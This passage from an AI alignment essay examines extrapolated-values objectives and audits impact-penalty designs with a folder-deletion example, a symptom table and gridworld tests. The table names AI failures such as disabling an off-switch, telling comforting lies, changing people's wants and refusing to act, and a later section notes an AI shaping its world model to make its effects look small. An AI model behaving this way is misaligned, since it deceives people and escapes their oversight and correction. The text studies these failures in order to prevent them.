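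| Hibbard's formula | What a simulated visit shows | Today, regularly updated | Ordinary |
| Trott's prompt | Unspecified | Before superintelligence | Ordinary, with time to think |

Less able judges are easier to predict and more likely to give answers we would recognise as our own, but they are also more likely to repeat our mistakes.

### Is a good estimate enough?

The philosophical objections to ideal advisors may matter less here, because CEV only has to estimate people's values well enough to produce a good outcome. On this reading, the parliament of a person's possible selves described in the last section avoids three of Sobel's objections. The selves vote and trade, so nobody has to choose one voice. No single self has to live through every life and forget each one, which removes the worries about madness and suddenly recovered memories.

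This reply works as long as something can correct the estimate. A doctor's estimate of a dose is useful because the patient's reaction will reveal a serious error. But if an AI takes the parliament's verdict as its final objective, it has no other standard to check the verdict against. The estimate then in effect defines the objective, and the AI will pursue the mistaken parts as hard as the correct ones. The reply is therefore stronger for a design that uses the verdict once, to choose a system that people can still change, than for one that follows it permanently.

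Members of the parliament may also vote for the wrong reasons. An extrapolated self could favour whichever life would make the person most like itself, or prolong the debate to keep existing. Sobel's worry that an idealised self might despise an ordinary life still applies, since a parliament could contain many such selves.

The rules for bargaining matter as well. In Bostrom's original parliament, if the members can't agree, one of them is chosen at random and gets to decide everything. A note added to Arbital's page in 2023 accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of the members really want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect

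0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would therefore accept a deal that gives the hostile 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. The note concludes that this is more than enough reason to reject the random choice as a starting point. If failed talks instead left things as they are, the threat would disappear, but anyone content with the present could block every improvement.

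### What if the extrapolations disagree?

CEV needs a reasonable amount of agreement, both between people and between the different ways in which one person might develop. A comment under Trott's post lists reasons to doubt that there would be enough. A person's mood when they first hear an argument may affect whether they come to trust it. Different experiences can lead a person to different values. There is also no standard way to make someone more intelligent, so the designer has to choose which parts of the mind to improve. Joe Carlsmith has argued that even people who agree today might disagree widely after enough reflection.

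These arguments are more damaging to a complete set of values than to individual conclusions. Suppose reflection must settle 20 separate moral questions, and on each one 90% of a person's possible extrapolations reach the same answer. Two extrapolations picked at random will agree on any one question 82% of the time, but on all 20 only about 2% of the time. An AI that needs one complete set of values therefore has no stable target, but there are still 20 fairly firm answers for an AI that acts only where agreement is strong.

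Arbital takes the second approach. If extrapolated people agree that they don't want an AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and leave the choice of toppings to them. If they seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad method of extrapolation and should reconsider it. Following this advice repeatedly is risky, because the method that finally looks acceptable may only be the first one whose faults are hard to see.

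Another reply is to extrapolate less. The results might be stable for a person who is twice as intelligent and thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, even if they do not converge as those quantities grow further. The designer could stop there and treat the result as a direction to move in. One could also reply that many different futures would be far better than the present, so an AI that picked any of them would do well. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting either means giving up the hope that the procedure will identify a single answer, and the designer again has to decide where to stop.

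### Who counts as a judge?

The people whose wishes the AI extrapolates decide what happens to everyone else. CEV starts with all living humans and lets them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Until animals are included, their interests count only if people care about them. Arbital suggests that this might be enough to protect animals, because a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to them could outweigh a majority that has little to gain from it.

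Yudkowsky uses the case of infants to argue against extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. A six-month-old does not aim to become a human adult. Its parents have that aim for it, so a literal extrapolation of the infant might produce a very powerful infant. A collective procedure can also switch to separate wishes later, whereas a system of separate wishes has no way to rewrite its own rules.

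Hibbard needs several rules to keep the AI from changing the set of judges in its favour. Only people alive at the time of planning count, which removes the incentive to create people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies after that stays in the average with a score of 0, because removing them would reward the AI for killing people who are dissatisfied. Parents or guardians answer on behalf of young children. The existing members decide by consensus which new beings to admit, including beings created by new means.

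Even with everyone included, the majority may treat the rest badly. The formula therefore gives more weight to gains for people with low scores. For example, if each score u becomes log2(1 + u), raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.126 to the total before averaging, while raising them from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.078. Hibbard also considers scoring each future by its least satisfied person, but then one person whom nothing could satisfy would make every future score equally badly.

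CEV has no such protection built in. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which only 20% of people, when extrapolated, care about kindness. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20%. A bill of rights would prevent this, but Yudkowsky refuses to write one into the starting procedure because he expects to get at least three out of any ten rights wrong. The remaining safeguard is that the programmers, or the person they appoint to check the outcome, can decide not to run the AI.

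## Testing an objective for hidden assumptions

Anyone who writes or judges an objective of this kind can look for its unstated choices before training anything, using only a small example and some arithmetic.

1. Write down every blank and how the proposal fills it, including the ones it fills by default. The blanks are the goals, the body, the knowledge, the starting point and horizon, the capability, other people's behaviour, the route into the score, the baseline and the world model. Naiff and Goel single out the last because the AI uses its own model of the world to predict both what it will cause and what would have happened anyway.
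2. Pick a situation with two or three possible actions, in which it is clear what the AI should do.
3. Calculate the score of each action and note which is best.
4. Change one setting, leave the others alone and calculate again. At least one of the settings should describe real people.
5. Mark every setting that changes the best action, and find the point at which it changes.

The comparison is between actions rather than scores, because a penalty can double without affecting what the AI does, and a small change can reverse its choice when two actions have nearly equal scores.

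### A deleted folder

Suppose an AI gains 0.3 by deleting a folder that a person may need later. If the folder stays, the person can open it in one step, which is worth 0.99 with γ = 0.99. With λ = 1, the penalty is the amount by which the deletion lowers the hypothetical agent's value for the goal of opening the folder.

| Hypothetical agent | Value after deletion | Loss | AI's net gain | Does the AI delete? |
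|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once, restores the folder in 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.086 | 0.214 | Yes |
| Finds the restoring procedure one time in a hundred | 0.009 | 0.981 | −0.681 | No |
| Needs 100 steps | 0.366 | 0.624 | −0.324 | No |
| Starts after the trash is emptied | 0 | 0.99 | −0.69 | No |

The AI deletes the folder if the agent can restore it in fewer than 37 steps. If the agent needs 10 steps once it knows the procedure, the AI deletes the folder when the agent has more than a 76% chance of finding that procedure. A designer can compare these figures with how real people perform by asking a few to restore a folder and timing them.

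Less conspicuous settings matter just as much.

- If the penalty is an average over four goals and only one needs the folder, even a permanent loss costs just 0.248. The AI then deletes the folder in all four rows.
- With γ = 0.999, an agent that needs 100 steps loses only 0.094, so the AI deletes.
- If the objective measures the AI's abilities and the AI has a private copy, the loss is zero.
- If the trash is emptied every night but the AI's model says every month, the AI will use the first row when the last one is true.
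- If λ is below 0.30, the AI deletes in every row, and if it is above 3.5, it never does. Only between those values does the choice of hypothetical agent matter.

Changing one setting at a time can miss changes that affect the AI's decision only in combination. An agent that needs 30 steps loses 0.250, and one that needs 10 steps but finds the procedure only 80% of the time loses 0.267. The AI deletes the folder in both cases, so neither change seems important. But an agent with both handicaps loses 0.398, and the AI leaves the folder alone. Nine settings make 36 pairs, which a program can check quickly in an example this small.

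When the best action depends on a setting that nobody can determine, the designer can have the AI ask first. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the AI needs feedback, as well as a deterrent. In this example, the AI would ask before deleting if any plausible setting gave a loss above 0.3.

### From symptom to cause

The same blanks help to explain bad behaviour after it appears. The table lists the most likely cause of each symptom.

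| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stops events it didn't cause | Starting-state baseline, or a reward for keeping options open with no baseline |
| Undoes its own task | Inaction baseline combined with a one-off task reward |
| Leaves delayed harm uncorrected | Stepwise baseline |
| Disables its off-switch | The hypothetical agent takes over too early, or only losses count |
| Never acts or never finishes | λ is too high, or the end of a run counts as a loss of ability |
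| Ignores some kinds of damage | No goal depends on the damaged thing, or γ is too low |
| Destroys or withholds information | The hypothetical agent already knows it, or gains in ability cost as much as losses |
| Tells people comforting lies | The score uses what people expect to achieve |
| Offers too many or too complicated options | The hypothetical agent is too capable |
| Replaces useful options with useless ones | Every state counts equally |
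| Restricts its own equipment | The penalty depends on the AI's own future choices |
| Hands work to a subagent | Only the AI's abilities count |
| Obstructs bystanders | Only one person's abilities count |
| Changes what people want | The judge's values date from after the AI's influence |

The same symptom can have several causes, so the designer should change the suspected setting and check whether the behaviour goes away. A test should also measure whether the AI does its job, because an AI that does nothing will show hardly any of these symptoms.

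### What toy environments can reveal

Many experiments on side effects use small grids like those in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each environment in that paper has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score. In its version of the crate puzzle, wedging the crate in a corner takes two fewer steps than the detour. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses five of these grids, the short route earns a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, and both ignored whether the agent could move the crate back.

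The grids have at most 100 cells and little else that could explain such a failure, so a method that fails there is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment. Leike and colleagues call the grids minimal safety checks, and add that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there are none.

Passing a test is much less informative than failing one, partly because the agent may have too little to gain from the harmful action. In the crate puzzle, any penalty of more than two points for wedging the crate makes the agent take the detour. Similarly, if deleting the folder gained the AI only 0.05, it would leave the folder alone in all four rows of the table. A designer who tested only that case would conclude that the choice of hypothetical agent didn't matter.

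An agent may also have learned to pass a particular test without learning the behavior it was meant to check. When Leike and colleagues changed the layout of a grid containing lava, their trained agents sometimes ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. The method in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) stopped a cleaning agent from hiding or abandoning dirt, but the study used a single fixed layout and makes no claim about others. The agent also left two of the four pieces of dirt uncleaned, so the result is stronger evidence of safety than of usefulness.

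Language models have the same difficulty with unfamiliar tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models trained to ask for confirmation before using tools with risky effects. Models that never saw a description of those effects tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it with new tools. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions was one remedy. This is promising for objectives that depend on consequences, since it suggests that an agent can apply a safety habit more widely if it knows what its actions do.

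Gridworlds also provide conditions that an open setting doesn't: the designer knows every state, the no-op is harmless, and the planning agents receive a perfect model. Naiff and Goel propose toy worlds in which the AI sees only part of its surroundings and relies on an imperfect model that changes as it learns. They want to know whether a measure that matches people's idea of impact at first would still match it after the AI has learned more. They also warn that an AI penalised according to its own model has a reason to adopt a model in which its effects look small. This problem can't arise in a test where the program reads the true state.

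Lindner and colleagues recommend a series of test environments that increasingly resemble the real one. They compare this with testing a financial trading AI, which a designer can run on past market data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. For the folder, the designer might start with the table, move to a copy of a real disk, and then test cases such as a full trash or a person on holiday for a month. This would find more faults, but the designer still has to think of the extreme cases.

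### Can a measure be neutral, safe and useful?

Even if the audit finds no faults in any case the designer tried, there may be a limit on what such a measure can do. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while still leaving the AI able to do useful things. Shah thinks research has concentrated on the first two demands and neglected the third. The main criticism in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure* was likewise that an AUP agent might not be able to do anything useful.

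An objective can easily meet two of the demands, preventing any catastrophe the AI might cause and involving no human values. If the task can earn at most 1, a penalty of 2 for everything except doing nothing meets both, but it also prevents the AI from doing any work.

Suppose a disk holds one folder of family photos and one of junk, and the AI gains 0.3 by permanently deleting either. A neutral measure assigns both deletions the same loss, 0.99. The AI therefore keeps both folders if λ is above 0.30 and deletes both if λ is below 0.30. No value of λ makes it delete only the junk, because the measure doesn't reflect that somebody cares about the photos.

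Neutral physical measures have a similar problem. Naiff and Goel recount Stuart Armstrong's argument that an AI whose actions slightly unbalanced the Earth would shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

Turner replied that Shah's claim covers all possible measures, and that it is hard to tell what is impossible from what people don't yet see how to do. Nobody had yet described a terrible outcome that had a low impact by an objective standard. Turner also thought that catastrophes mostly happen because an AI gains power, which a designer can penalise without knowing what people value. Krakovna doubted this, because an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory might let one escape and cause a pandemic without gaining power. A penalty only on gains in the AI's ability to do its own task would discourage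 the AI from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

If catastrophes do stand out, a designer can get useful work from the AI by starting with a high λ and lowering it slowly. Turner requires every catastrophe to incur, for example, at least ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan the designer would accept. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 0.5 with a penalty of 0.1, and a catastrophic one earns 1 with a penalty of 1. The AI prefers the reasonable plan to doing nothing once λ is below 5, and prefers the catastrophe only when λ is below 0.56, which leaves a wide safe range. If the catastrophe's penalty were only 0.2, there would be no safe range, because the AI would go straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe as λ fell below 5. Lindner and colleagues warn about this jump. Overman and Bayati adjust λ automatically, raising it after each observed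 failure and lowering it otherwise, which suits small, repeated harms better than a disaster that happens once.

Others would relax the demand for neutrality. Krakovna argued that neutrality isn't important in itself, and that a measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of human values. Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think it would be easier. The measure has to be accurate only for the mild actions the AI should choose between, as long as it steers the AI away from the rest. It can err on the side of caution, though this would make the AI somewhat less useful. People also agree more about which changes are big than about which are good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have said that invading Poland was a big change. Where people disagree, the AI can treat an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is, although with millions of people that rule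 might leave the AI very little it could do.

Daniel Filan suspected that a good measure would need about as much human input as teaching the AI people's values directly, in which case a designer could teach the values instead. Filan called this more an impression than a belief. The suspicion seems too pessimistic for narrow jobs. To clear the disk safely, the AI needs to know which folders people want to keep, not everything they value.

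Designers can't list every harm, but they often know clearly what benefit they want. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein therefore propose building a specific exception for that benefit into an otherwise cautious AI. An exception for the junk folder would let the AI delete it while the penalty still protected the photos. The exception has to be narrow, because the AI wouldn't be penalized for anything the exception permits.

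*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* answers the critics by proposing more modest roles for impact measures. It suggests, among other things, combining a measure with an objective that already roughly reflects what people value, so that mistakes in the objective do less damage when the AI pursues it very hard. The objective then supplies the information about values, and the measure doesn't have to be safe by itself. In 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks and for AIs less capable than humans, and a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists. Turner had earlier described Shah's three demands as about right.

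Exceptions and short lists work less well when the task itself requires large changes. Shah gave the example of designing a robot to care for elderly people, and tentatively thought an AI using AUP couldn't do this with a low impact. A successful design would change the lives of patients, families and nurses, and the AI would have to know which of those changes they wanted.
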